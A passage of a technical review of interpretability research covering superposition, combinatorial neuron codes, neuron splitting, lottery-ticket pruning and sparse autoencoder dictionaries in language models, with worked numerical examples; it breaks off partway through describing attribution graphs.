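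*The Sign Code* (2026) analyses the signs of activations throughout deep networks, rather than the signs of weights. Activations change with every input, while weights stay fixed after training. The paper splits each neuron's output into a sign and a magnitude and changes one or the other. Flipping 20% of the signs reduced accuracy to chance. Replacing every magnitude in every layer reduced accuracy much less, and hardly at all in residual networks, where each layer adds its result to a running total.

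The contrast may partly reflect the size of the changes, because flipping a sign moves a neuron's output by twice its magnitude. If the finding holds when the changes are equally large, it would suggest that the pattern of which neurons are on or off carries much of the information in deep classifiers, as it does in the hand-built Boolean design. It would not show which features are behind those patterns or which neurons encode those features.

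The hand-built design would make a good first test for any method of finding D, because its factors are known. An experimenter could hide them, give an analyst only the multiplied matrices, and check each recovered code against the original. Results from a trained network with two hidden layers would be harder to check, because training might produce intermediate features that the experimenter never specified.

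## A 50-neuron network that computes 100 functions

The Boolean networks began to make errors at about one clause per neuron, so they never clearly computed more functions than they had neurons. Other researchers tried to train a network that does, using continuous inputs instead of logical ones. Their first network got good results, but not by computing in superposition. A version from July 2026 probably does compute in superposition, and its neurons form codes much like those in the Boolean networks.

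### The original network

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, designed the network to test a method that splits trained weights into components. It has 100 inputs, which are mostly zero and otherwise lie between −1 and 1. For each input x, it should output x + ReLU(x). A fixed random matrix maps the inputs to 1,000 numbers. Fifty ReLU neurons take these numbers as input and add their results to them, and the transpose of the same matrix converts the sums into 100 outputs. This addition, called a residual connection, carries the original values through to the output and so supplies the x in x + ReLU(x). The neurons therefore only need to compute the 100 ReLUs.

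A simple solution is to compute 50 of the ReLUs exactly and ignore the other 50. When an ignored input is active, its squared error averages 1/6, so the average over all 100 functions is 1/12, or 0.0833. The trained network reached an average error of about 0.06 and handled all its inputs about equally well. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation. They suspected that it depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should, and that the two might be "subtly distinct phenomena".

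### What the residual connection added

Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are only nearly perpendicular. Two of them typically overlap by about 0.03, so the residual connection adds about 3% of every active input, with a plus or minus sign, to each of the other outputs. The neurons have to correct for this. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, showed that the whole network is equivalent to a plain one-layer network trained on

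y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the mixing matrix M holds the overlaps with their signs reversed.

It seems odd that extra noise in the target could make the task easier, but a made-up case with two functions and one neuron shows how it can. Suppose one input is active at a time, and the mixing adds 0.3 times each input to the other one's target:

| Active input | Clean targets | Targets with mixing |
|---|---|---|
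| x₁ = 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.3 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0, 1 | 0.3, 1 |
| x₁ = −1 | 0, 0 | 0, −0.3 |
| x₂ = −1 | 0, 0 | −0.3, 0 |

On the clean targets, one neuron can't bring the total squared error below 1. With mixing, it can compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and send 0.65 times the result to both outputs. Each of the four numbers in the first two rows is then wrong by 0.35. In the last two rows the neuron outputs 0, which is wrong by 0.3 on two numbers. The total squared error is 4 × 0.35² + 2 × 0.3² = 0.67. This is a third lower, but the neuron doesn't distinguish the two functions, since its two outputs are always equal. Stronger mixing eventually increases the total error, because the errors in the last two rows keep growing.

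Bhagat and colleagues found the same pattern. The loss fell as they increased the standard deviation of the entries in M to about 0.03, then rose as they increased it further. With M set to zero, the network did no better than the simple solution of ignoring half the functions. They also trained a network with mixing, then continued training it without mixing. The loss immediately returned to the level of the simple solution, so the mixing had done more than help training find a good way to compute the ReLUs.

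The neurons mostly read from and wrote to the 50 directions that M strengthens most, much as the neuron in the example reads x₁ + x₂. The example extends to 100 functions and 50 neurons if we treat the layer as linear for positive inputs and assume it outputs zero for negative ones. With a random symmetric M, this rough estimate gives a minimum loss of about 0.063 at a standard deviation of about 0.028, close to the trained results.

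The "probably" in the paper's title is still fair. Shi and colleagues note that the paper's curves come from single training runs without error bars. Bhagat and colleagues also built weights from M alone, which beat the simple solution but didn't match the trained network. The simple solution's loss is exactly 0.0833 only on clean targets.

They cleared up the doubt about sparsity. Networks trained on inputs that are active at least 20% of the time learn a different solution, in which they compute about half the functions with one neuron each and add a constant offset to the rest. Braun and colleagues had tested each network only at the sparsity it was trained on, which hid the difference between the two kinds of solution.

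### Squared errors and fourth powers

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, so that the target was exactly ReLU(x). They also let the neurons read the 100 inputs directly, and found the same solution when they put the random embedding back. About two inputs were active at a time. With the usual squared error, the network still computed only half the functions. When they trained it to minimise the average fourth power of the error instead, the result was completely different.

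The code from the four-neuron example at the start shows why. Take six inputs, give each one weight 1 on its own pair of neurons, and leave out the biases. For the decoder, use the pseudoinverse of these weights, which is the linear map that comes closest to undoing them. If one input is 1 and the rest are 0, the decoder returns 2/3 for that input, 1/6 for each of the four inputs that share a neuron with it, and −1/3 for the one that doesn't. The alternative is to give four inputs a neuron each and ignore the other two. These are the total errors:

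| Inputs tested | Power of the error | Four functions exact, two ignored | All six share neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each input alone, at 1 | Squared | 2 | 2 |
| Each input alone, at 1 | Fourth | 2 | 0.17 |
| Every pair, at 1 or −1 each | Squared | 20 | 28 |
| Every pair, at 1 or −1 each | Fourth | 20 | 7.2 |

An ignored function has an error of 1, which stays 1 at any power. Sharing replaces this error with many smaller ones, which the fourth power nearly eliminates. An error of 1/3 becomes 1/9 when squared but only 1/81 at the fourth power.

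The tie in the first row is expected, because with one positive input active at a time, 50 neurons can never achieve a lower total squared error than they would by computing 50 functions exactly and ignoring the rest. All their outputs are combinations of the same 50 patterns, and no such set of outputs comes closer to the 100 correct ones. With two active inputs, sharing neurons adds further error, because a negative input can cancel a positive one on a neuron they share. Training to minimize squared error therefore doesn't favor sharing neurons in this task.

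Losses with other exponents above 2 spread the error over the 100 functions about as evenly as the fourth power does. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tried exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8, and divided the standard deviation of the functions' errors by their mean. This ratio is 1 if half the functions are exact and the other half are equally wrong. It was 0.999 for squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for all the higher exponents, with almost no variation across ten training runs.

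Borobia and colleagues, a separate group, found a similar contrast in 400 small networks of various widths. They measured how many features could be active before a linear rule could no longer reliably detect every feature. After training on squared error, detection could fail with only one feature active. After training on the fourth power of the error, detection was guaranteed for about four active features in the narrowest networks and ten in the widest. They warn that a random arrangement of directions also spreads features evenly. The advantage of the trained networks over an untrained code shrank from 42% to 18% as width increased. The results support the claim that the loss has an effect, but provide little evidence about whether the networks learned codes.

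### Five to seven neurons per function

In the fourth-power network, the weights from inputs to neurons fall into two groups, one around 0.34 and the other around −0.02. An input's code is the set of neurons on which it has a large weight. Each code has five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to ten to twelve codes. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used a cutoff of 0.05 to separate large weights from small ones, but since the small weights are mostly negative, the signs alone would be enough to identify nearly all of the codes.

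The decoder is close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, with a cosine similarity of 0.996. Because the codes overlap little, this is roughly the same as reading each function from the neurons in its own code. Without the scaling, the pseudoinverse would return only about half of each active input, since there are half as many neurons as inputs. The trained network returns about 81%. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim attribute the remaining shortfall to interference, because shrinking all the outputs also shrinks the false signals in the inactive ones.

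The network approximates all 100 functions, but with small errors almost everywhere. If 50 neurons return 81% of every input, these false signals make the total squared error for single positive inputs at least 38% higher than if the network computed 50 functions exactly and ignored the rest. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report much lower squared errors, but they measured each output only when its own input was positive, which leaves out the false signals in the other outputs. Whether approximating 100 functions is better than computing 50 exactly depends on how much large errors matter.

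To test whether the codes identify the functions, the researchers recorded the hidden activations for one input, moved the same values onto the neurons of another input's code, and checked which output was largest. For every pair of codes of equal length, the largest output was the one belonging to the new code. The choice of neurons therefore determines which function the decoder reports, and the exact values on them matter much less. However, the test is a lenient measure of accuracy because it only requires the right output to be the largest.

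### Rebuilding the network from its codes

A stricter test is to rebuild the network from the codes and measure its loss. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced all the input weights with two numbers, one for neurons in a code and one for neurons outside it. For the decoder, they used the pseudoinverse multiplied by a third number. They did the same with codes that they designed themselves:

| Codes | Weights and decoder | Loss relative to the trained network |
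|---|---|---|
| Random, five neurons each | Three numbers | 1.90 |
| Equal use of every neuron | Three numbers | 1.67 |
| Random, with overlaps reduced | Three numbers | 1.36 |
| Equal use, with overlaps reduced | Three numbers | 1.12 |
| Trained | Three numbers | 1.13 |
| Trained | Individual input weights, pseudoinverse decoder | 1.05 |
| Trained | Two input weights, trained decoder | 1.06 |

For comparison, ignoring half the functions gives a loss about 28 times that of the trained network, and adding the best constant offset to the ignored outputs only lowers this to 26 times. By that standard, even the random codes do well, and three numbers plus the list of codes describe most of what the network does.

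To reduce overlaps, they repeatedly picked two connections between inputs and neurons and swapped their neurons, keeping the swap unless it increased the sum of the squared overlaps. This helps because the loss raises errors to the fourth power, so a few pairs with large overlaps can account for most of it. Among 100 random five-neuron codes, about 24 of the 4,950 pairs would share at least three neurons on average.

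The particular codes that training found don't seem to be special, since a designed set works slightly better with the same three numbers. The designed networks lack the fine adjustment of individual weights. In the trained network, neurons that belong to more codes have smaller weights, as one would expect if training compensates for heavy use, and this accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the weights. But when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted individual weights to a designed set in which every neuron belongs to the same number of codes, the weights varied almost as much. They don't know why, and they haven't explained the small differences between the trained decoder and the pseudoinverse.

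They also tried two versions that compress the inputs into fewer numbers before they reach the neurons, which the square embeddings in the Boolean experiments did not do. With 100 inputs compressed into 50 numbers, the errors were less evenly spread than before, at 0.20 on the same measure, but still far from the squared-error network's 0.999. With 1,000 inputs, 500 numbers and 500 neurons, the figure was 0.06. They didn't look for codes in either version, so we don't know whether training produces codes when the inputs are already in superposition.

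### Gibson's network

Codes can also form without the unusual loss. In *Neural networks learn Bloom filters*, Gibson (2026) trained a network with one hidden layer to recognise which tokens are in a small set. The input is a sum of the tokens' embeddings, each multiplied by a random positive number. Whatever those numbers are, the network should give equal probability to every token in the set and none to the others. The vocabulary has many more tokens than the network has dimensions to represent them. Training minimised the KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct ones and is closely related to the loss normally used to train language models.

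A Bloom filter is a compact way to store a set. Each possible member has a code of a few bits, and adding a member switches its bits on. An item counts as present if all its bits are on, so the filter never misses a member, but it sometimes reports an item that nobody added. In the four-neuron code, for example, if a (neurons 1 and 2) and d (neurons 2 and 3) are in the set, then neurons 1, 2 and 3 are on, so b (neurons 1 and 3) appears to be in the set too.

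Gibson's network seems to work in much the same way. Its input weights give each token a binary code, and the hidden layer evens out the activations so that a neuron is about equally active whether one token or several activate it. The decoder reads each token from exactly the neurons in its code. If all the neurons in an absent token's code are active, the network gives that token about the same probability as the real members, as a Bloom filter would. If one of those neurons is inactive, the probability is much lower.

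The two networks deal with interference differently. The fourth power favors small errors spread over every output, whereas Gibson's network is almost exactly right on most inputs and clearly wrong on a few. On any one input, overlap between the codes of the tokens in the set even helps, because fewer neurons are active and false matches are less likely.

Gibson considers the explanation incomplete because it doesn't account for how nearly equal the probabilities are. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report almost the same gaps for both networks. For each one, nobody has fully explained why the weights within a code vary, and the trained version outperforms the designed ones.

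### How far this supports combinatorial codes

The two networks provide evidence that codes also occur outside Boolean formulas and outside the work of the group that proposed them. They have continuous inputs and many outputs, and the fourth-power network has twice as many functions as neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compare its codes to the random sparse codes that Hänni and colleagues proposed in theory. The resemblance is limited because the theory concerns Boolean ANDs and relies on error correction between layers, while this network has only one hidden layer. The model's history is also not fully independent, because the original network, the critique and the new version share a senior author, as Shi and colleagues point out.

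The larger gap is that none of the 100 functions combines inputs. The fourth-power network therefore supports the idea that features have small, overlapping sets of neurons, but it can't show whether those sets bring related inputs together, which is the other half of feature channel coding.

*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) did train a network to combine inputs, by computing the AND of every pair. Its input weights also took two values, but its circuits were dense, with each AND read from a large combination of neurons instead of a small code. Freezing the first layer at random values gave a similar pattern, and the two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor. This doesn't count strongly against feature channel coding, because each input belongs to an AND with every other input, and Adler and Shavit's design doesn't give inputs used that heavily a separate code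 for each AND.

A fairer test would keep the 50 neurons and the fourth-power loss but replace the 100 ReLUs with 100 functions of two inputs each, such as ReLU(x + y − 1). No two functions would share an input. If feature channel coding is right, the two inputs of each function should have large positive weights on the same few neurons.

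## Pruning and widening networks with known codes

Most of the evidence so far comes from unmodified trained networks. A harder test is to change a network and try to predict the effect from its codes. Two groups of experiments do this with Boolean networks, one by dividing neurons into smaller ones and the other by removing many of the weights.

### Dividing neurons

In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong and colleagues gave trained networks more neurons without giving them more nonzero weights. They call the procedure fixed-parameter expansion. With an expansion factor of 2, it has five steps:

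1. Replace each hidden neuron with two children that have the same bias as the parent.
2. Divide the parent's input weights between the children. Each weight goes to one child, and the other child gets a zero in its place.
3. Give both children a copy of the parent's output weights.
4. Set the smallest weights in the network to zero until the number of nonzero weights is back to what it was.
5. Continue training with the zeros fixed.

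Step 2 can follow the formula or ignore it. In clause splitting, all the variables of a clause go to the same child, while random splitting assigns each weight by chance. Suppose a neuron has weight 1 on the four variables of clause A and the four of clause B, and a bias of −3. The last column shows an unlucky random split, in which one child receives a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂ and the other receives the rest:

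| True variables | Original neuron | Children, split by clause | Children, unlucky random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄ (A holds) | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| a₁, a₂, b₁, b₂ (neither holds) | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

The original neuron can't distinguish the two inputs. Splitting it by clause makes them distinguishable, but after a random split the child neurons fail to detect the satisfied clause and respond to the mixture. If the network computes with these codes, splitting by clause should therefore help far more than splitting at random.

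Kong and colleagues tried clause splitting and random splitting on a network with eight hidden neurons and a formula with eight clauses of four variables each, with no variable in more than one clause. The original network was 78.7% accurate and had clear codes for only four of the clauses. After clause splitting and further training, it had clear codes for all eight and was 99.4% accurate. Random splitting split many codes across the child neurons, but accuracy still rose to 88.7%.

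Kong and colleagues repeated the experiment with other sizes, running each five times. With eight clauses, the benefit of splitting shrank as the original network got wider, as one would expect if splitting relieves crowding. With eight neurons, the benefit grew as they added clauses, then levelled off or declined beyond about 16 clauses. They suggest that this happens because even the widened network eventually runs out of capacity.

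The earlier packing estimate, jl/(16k), doesn't predict this plateau. Each clause has its own four variables, so l = 4k and the estimate is always j/4 codes per clause. The number of true variables also grew with the formula, from 8–12 per True input with eight clauses to 16–24 with 16 clauses, so more interference could explain the plateau equally well. With a learned embedding in front of the network, however, the gain was about 7 percentage points for 32 clauses, compared with just under 6 for eight.

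### Why random splitting helps

Kong and colleagues explain the success of random splitting by counting collisions, which occur when one neuron receives all the variables of two different clauses. They calculate that for clauses of four variables and an expansion factor of 2, random connections reduce the expected number of collisions by a factor of about 128.

Random connections achieve this largely by breaking up the clauses. The same calculation requires every clause to have at least one neuron that receives all four of its variables. For eight clauses, it guarantees this with 95% probability only if the original network has at least 41 neurons, and the network in the example had eight. Dividing each neuron's 32 inputs into random halves leaves about 43% of the clauses without such a neuron.

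Since the network was still 88.7% accurate, it probably detected some clauses in pieces. One child can compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and the other ReLU(x₃ + x₄ − 1). Their outputs add up to 2 when all four variables are true and to at most 1 otherwise, so the output layer can recognise the clause although neither child computes it. This is less reliable than a proper code, because two clauses that each have only one pair true also add up to 2. But a network can do fairly well this way without strict codes, in which every neuron computes the whole feature.

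Collisions can't be the full explanation, though. A neuron that receives all eight clauses has 28 pairs of clauses. Clause splitting leaves 12 pairs if each child gets four clauses, whereas random splitting leaves less than one on average. If only collisions mattered, random splitting should work much better, but it was 10.7 points less accurate. This difference suggests that keeping a clause's variables together matters, and it is the best evidence for codes in these experiments.

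Two other measures of interference don't explain the difference either. Feature capacity measures how much of the available space each feature has to itself, and its total can be at most 8 for eight clauses. The total averaged 3.9 in the original networks, 7.0 after clause splitting and 6.8 after random splitting. The average cosine similarity between neurons' weights fell from 0.29 to 0.15 after clause splitting and 0.17 after random splitting. Part of this improvement is automatic, because two children of the same parent share no inputs, so their weights are at right angles.

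Clause splitting also builds the formula into the connections, an advantage that an analyst of a real network would lack. Kong and colleagues tried instead to infer the groups by clustering inputs with similar weights in the trained network. In the Boolean networks with a learned embedding, clustering worked no better than random splitting. With eight neurons and eight clauses, both methods raised accuracy from 80.2% to 85.7%.

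### Splitting neurons in image classifiers

The same was true of most of the image classifiers they tested. One group of classifiers had to sort the CIFAR-100 images into 100 classes, using descriptions of the images from CLIP, a pretrained vision model. As a control, Kong and colleagues also widened these networks with random connections that could overlap, so that two children of the same parent might share inputs:

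| Original neurons | Original network | Random split, no shared inputs | Random connections, overlap allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 50.9% | 51.0% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 65.8% | 64.8% |
| 32 | 76.4% | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| 128 | 79.2% | 79.4% | 79.1% |

Kong and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from separating the inputs, not from width alone. This fits the lower rows, where only the split without shared inputs beats the original. But in the upper rows, where the gains are large, overlapping connections do nearly as well or slightly better.

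A simpler explanation for the large gains is that a network with four hidden neurons has to distinguish 100 classes using four numbers. Splitting the neurons gives it more numbers, regardless of their codes. This would also explain why, with ten neurons, the gain rose from about 1 point for 40 classes to about 6 points for 100. Kong and colleagues interpret that result as a sign of interference, and the two explanations are hard to separate here. The Boolean networks have only one output, so this bottleneck doesn't affect them.

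Some of the largest improvements come from networks that had failed to train. When Kong and colleagues trained an image network and a four-neuron classifier together, the original scored 1% on 100 classes, no better than chance, so its rise to as much as 31% is little evidence about interference. In a five-layer classifier for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, splitting raised accuracy from 13.0% to 13.9% with six neurons per layer and from 46.9% to 47.0% with 16. Kong and colleagues call the method a proof of concept and leave large transformer models to future work.

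### Lottery tickets

Pruning instead removes weights from a network. According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin published in 2019, a large network contains a small subnetwork that can be trained alone to similar accuracy if it starts from its original initial weights. To find such a "winning ticket", one trains the full network, keeps the largest weights, resets them to their values before training, and trains again with all other weights fixed at zero. The list of surviving positions is called a mask. According to the forum post *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, the smallest ticket that solved the task in Frankle and Carbin's paper was 3.6% of the size of the full network.

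It is less clear what makes a ticket work. *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (Redman, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the mechanism as still unknown. It cites earlier work in which repeated pruning left neurons that each respond to a small patch of an image, which suggests that pruning can uncover useful structure. Bebchuk and Shavit propose that, in Boolean networks, this structure consists of places where codes can easily form, where a place is one neuron's four weights on one clause.

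They measure how close a place is to a code by counting wrong signs. Let u be the four weights, t a target pattern of 1s and −1s, and T the set of patterns that would count as a code on that neuron. The distance is

d(u, T) = the smallest number, over all t in T, of positions r where tᵣuᵣ < τ

The threshold τ excludes weights that have the right sign but are too small. Take the made-up weights (0.9, 0.6, −0.2, 0.7) and τ = 0.1:

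| Neuron | Closest target | Products tᵣuᵣ | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive witness | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.6, −0.2, 0.7 | 1 |
| Negative witness | 1, −1, −1, −1 | 0.9, −0.6, 0.2, −0.7 | 2 |

On a positive witness, only the third weight is wrong. If training raises it to 0.3, the distance falls to 0 and the place holds a 4P code. Bebchuk and Shavit also record the margin, which is the smallest of the four products for the best-fitting target. A larger margin means a more stable code, and here it rises from −0.2 to 0.3.

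### One network through the cycle

Bebchuk and Shavit follow one network in detail. The mask keeps the 25% of first-layer weights that were largest after training:

| State of the first layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All weights, trained | 0.978 |
| Masked, trained values | 0.725 |
| Masked, starting values | 0.856 |
| Masked, retrained from the starting values | 0.963 |

Surprisingly, the surviving weights work better at their starting values than at their trained ones. Bebchuk and Shavit attribute this to how masking changed the codes. It destroyed some of the codes in the trained layer but created many new ones in the starting layer.

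Removing weights can create codes because, with an embedding, a neuron's effective weight on a variable is a sum over all the embedding's outputs. Suppose the terms of that sum are 0.5, −0.4, −0.3 and 0.1. The total is −0.1, which has the wrong sign for a 4P code. If the mask keeps only the first term, the total becomes 0.5, which has the right sign. The mask comes from the trained network, so it still carries information about which terms to keep after the weights are reset to their starting values.

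The codes didn't all stay on the same neurons. After rewinding, one neuron was on course to hold four 4P codes, but retraining moved one of them to another neuron. Bebchuk and Shavit therefore argue that a ticket preserves a clause's code pattern somewhere in the layer, but not necessarily on the same neuron.

### Results over many runs

They also compared tickets with random masks, using five random starts for each of three kinds of embedding. To choose the tickets in this experiment, they estimated how much the loss would rise without each weight. Half the weights survived, so a layer with 32 neurons had as many nonzero weights as a full layer with 16:

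| First layer | Nonzero weights | Accuracy | Codes | Codes per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 neurons, full | 256 | 0.707 | 46.3 | 2.9 |
| 32 neurons, random mask | 256 | 0.736 | 97.8 | 3.1 |
| 32 neurons, ticket | 256 | 0.767 | 106.9 | 3.3 |
| 32 neurons, full | 512 | 0.771 | 105.5 | 3.3 |

The ticket nearly matched the full layer while using half the weights. The random mask also beat the smaller full layer, which agrees with the random-splitting results of Kong and colleagues. The number of codes predicts these accuracies poorly. The random mask has more than twice as many codes as the 16 full neurons and is 2.9 percentage points more accurate, while the ticket adds only nine more codes and another 3.1 points. Doubling the neurons also doubles the number of places where a code pattern can appear by chance.

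The ticket differs from a random mask in where its near-codes are, meaning the places at most one sign away from a code. Before retraining, near-codes made up 37% of all places with either mask. Among the places that later became codes, they made up 55% with the random mask and 69% with the ticket.

Chance could inflate these last two figures. If signs were coin tosses, there would be a 5/16 probability that a place on a positive witness was at most one sign away from a code, but an 11/16 probability on a negative witness, because four different patterns count as a 3N1P code. Networks with most of their codes on negative witnesses would therefore score highly even if the mask had no effect. Bebchuk and Shavit also plotted the two patterns separately during retraining, and for both, the places that became codes started closer to a code than the others did, so chance can't be the whole explanation.

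A larger problem is that these figures are calculated backwards from finished codes. Training leaves many signs unchanged, so finished codes will usually be fairly close to their starting signs. If each sign independently stayed the same with probability 0.7, 65% of finished codes would have started at most one sign away. A better test is to use the distances to choose a mask and then see how well the pruned network trains.

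### Codes compared with weight size

Bebchuk and Shavit ran this test too. They ranked places by their distance and margin, by how far they had moved towards a code since training began, or by both. They then kept the weights that contributed most to the highest-ranked places. For comparison, they built masks with established methods that score individual weights:

- Magnitude pruning keeps the weights that are largest at the time of pruning.
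- SNIP keeps the weights whose removal would affect the loss most, as estimated from gradients.
- GraSP tries to keep the weights that preserve the flow of gradients through the network.
- SynFlow scores weights by their contribution to paths through the network and needs no data.

The comparison covered two network widths, three numbers of clauses, three levels of pruning and six points in training, from the start to the twentieth pass through the data. The rules based on codes did best in most comparisons, both on accuracy and on the number of codes in the retrained network. SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow did worse on both measures. Magnitude pruning was only slightly less accurate than the code rules, but it recovered substantially fewer codes.

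Codes therefore predicted something that weight size did not, but mainly early in training. Magnitude pruning caught up on accuracy when the mask came from later in training, and Bebchuk and Shavit suggest that by then training has enlarged the weights that support codes. The advantage also depended on network size, since all the selection rules in their scaling experiment came close to perfect accuracy with 128 to 256 hidden neurons.

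The comparison favours the code rules in two ways. They use the clauses of the formula, which the established methods don't use, and they select for codes, so they can be expected to recover more of them. Their lead in accuracy is therefore more informative than the number of codes they recover, but it is narrow enough that it could come from using the formula.

Some masks chosen by distance to a code gave higher accuracy or more codes than masks chosen by initial weight size, even though they overlapped less with the mask from the fully trained network. This result is harder to explain by weight size, but it fits the idea that different sets of weights can support the same codes, so a good mask need not match the one that magnitude pruning finds after training.

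Kong, Adler and Shavit (2026), in *The feature-space alignment hypothesis for neural network sparsity*, tested pruning that deliberately preserves the feature structure. In their networks, accuracy collapsed under magnitude pruning at the point where the weights on the underlying features diverged from those of the full network. They then searched for sparse weights that kept the feature structure. With the same amount of retraining, these networks performed well at levels of pruning where magnitude pruning failed, on both logic and vision tasks. This is stronger evidence than the correlation between divergence and collapse alone, but it is not specific to codes. A sparse layer that closely reproduces the full layer's weights on every feature also gives each neuron nearly the same input as before, so it should work under almost any theory.

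Bebchuk and Shavit limit their claim to small networks that compute Boolean formulas. They expect the broader process, in which a mask changes the starting features and training develops some of them further, to carry over to other architectures, but they don't expect the 4P and 3N1P patterns to appear there unchanged. They also have no complete method for choosing which weights to keep once they have found a promising place, because each weight affects every clause through the embedding.

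### Pruned language models

In language models, researchers have studied pruning through sparse autoencoders instead of codes. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compared the features that autoencoders found before and after pruning in three families of models. Rarely active features survived much better than frequent ones, except where pruning was so severe that it destroyed nearly all features. The paper suggests as a possible explanation that rare features depend on weights that overlap less with those of other features. This resembles the finding in the Boolean networks that places on crowded neurons were less likely to become codes, but the paper doesn't identify the neurons that carry each feature.

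*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) examines when an autoencoder trained on the full model still works on the pruned one. The middle layers were more sensitive to pruning than the early or late ones, for every pruning method and level tested. Compared with pruning every layer equally, pruning them by different amounts at the same average sparsity preserved more of the autoencoder's quality and made the model better at predicting text. Counting codes before and after pruning would show whether crowded neurons explain the middle layers' greater sensitivity, but that requires knowing what each input to a middle layer represents.

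## Sparse feature dictionaries in large language models

Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder on any layer of a language model without knowing what the layer's inputs represent. They have therefore applied autoencoders to large commercial models, while sign-reading has worked only on small networks with labelled inputs. An autoencoder produces a dictionary, a long list of directions in activation space that are usually called latents. Each latent may correspond to one of the model's features, and much of the dispute over dictionaries is about how often it does.

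### Decomposing one activation vector

Let x be the list of activations at one point in the model. An autoencoder with F latents first computes how active each latent is, then rebuilds x from the active ones:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

The first line is the encoder, a layer of ReLU neurons with weights eᵢ and biases aᵢ. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each latent's direction dᵢ by the latent's activation and adds the results to a constant c.

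The next table applies a made-up dictionary of three latents to a layer with two neurons, with c = 0 and x = (1.2, 1.6):

| Latent | Encoder weights | Bias | Total | Activation | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −1 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | −2, 1 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | 1.5, 2 | −3 | 2 | 2 | (0.6, 0.8) |

Only latent 3 is active, and 2 × (0.6, 0.8) gives back (1.2, 1.6) exactly. But the same vector also equals 1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1), which would use latents 1 and 2. The training loss determines which decomposition the autoencoder prefers:

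loss = average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + … + f_F‖d_F‖)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises activity, weighted by λ. Each activation is multiplied by the length of its direction, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. Both decompositions reconstruct x perfectly, but the penalty is 2λ using latent 3 and 2.8λ using the other two, so the loss is lower with latent 3. This is true even if the model actually activated two separate features along the axes.

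The penalty also makes activations too small. With λ = 0.1, the best value for latent 3 is 1.95, because this reduces the penalty by 0.005 and adds only 0.0025 of error. Several newer designs control sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest activations on each input, BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

### The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary

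The best-known dictionary comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in March 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether a method that had worked on small models would work on a commercial one. Anthropic published the results in May 2024, and a preprint followed two years later.

They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream, the running total of the layers' results, halfway through the model. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any one token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 2% of the latents in the smallest dictionary and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. This left the largest dictionary with about 12 million working latents.

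To test what the latents do, Templeton and colleagues held them at chosen values while the model ran. One latent was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Another was active on many kinds of programming error but not on spelling mistakes in ordinary English. Raising it made the model predict an error message for correct code, and forcing it far below zero made the model predict the output that faulty code would have produced without the fault. A third was active on functions that perform addition. When they raised it on a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3.

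In these cases the interventions confirmed descriptions that had been based only on when the latents were active. Shi and colleagues count the interventions as evidence that the individual latents tested meet level 5, causal deployment. They add that the examples are selected successes, with intervention strengths tuned by hand.

A latent's activity alone was a poor guide to its importance. Templeton and colleagues asked a language model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They set latents to zero one at a time and found that the five most important stood for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. The California latent was only the 97th most active on the prompt. They call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts the method found no interesting intermediate steps.

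The dictionaries were also far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. A concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. By that rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working latents. The researchers thought it likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of all the features, and that finding the rest with the same method would take much more computing power than training the model had. Several latents can still jointly represent a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

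### From latents to circuits

A dictionary for one layer describes what the activations contain, but not how the model computed them. To study the computation, researchers use transcoders, which imitate the model's MLP blocks. These blocks are layers of neurons like those in the Boolean networks, and they alternate with attention layers, which move information from one token to another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent can contribute to the output of its own block and every later one.

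An attribution graph uses transcoders to trace how the model arrived at its output on one prompt. Building it takes five steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the attention patterns and the factors that rescale activations between layers.
2. Replace each MLP block with its transcoder.
3. Add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real block's output. The node supplies exactly the difference.
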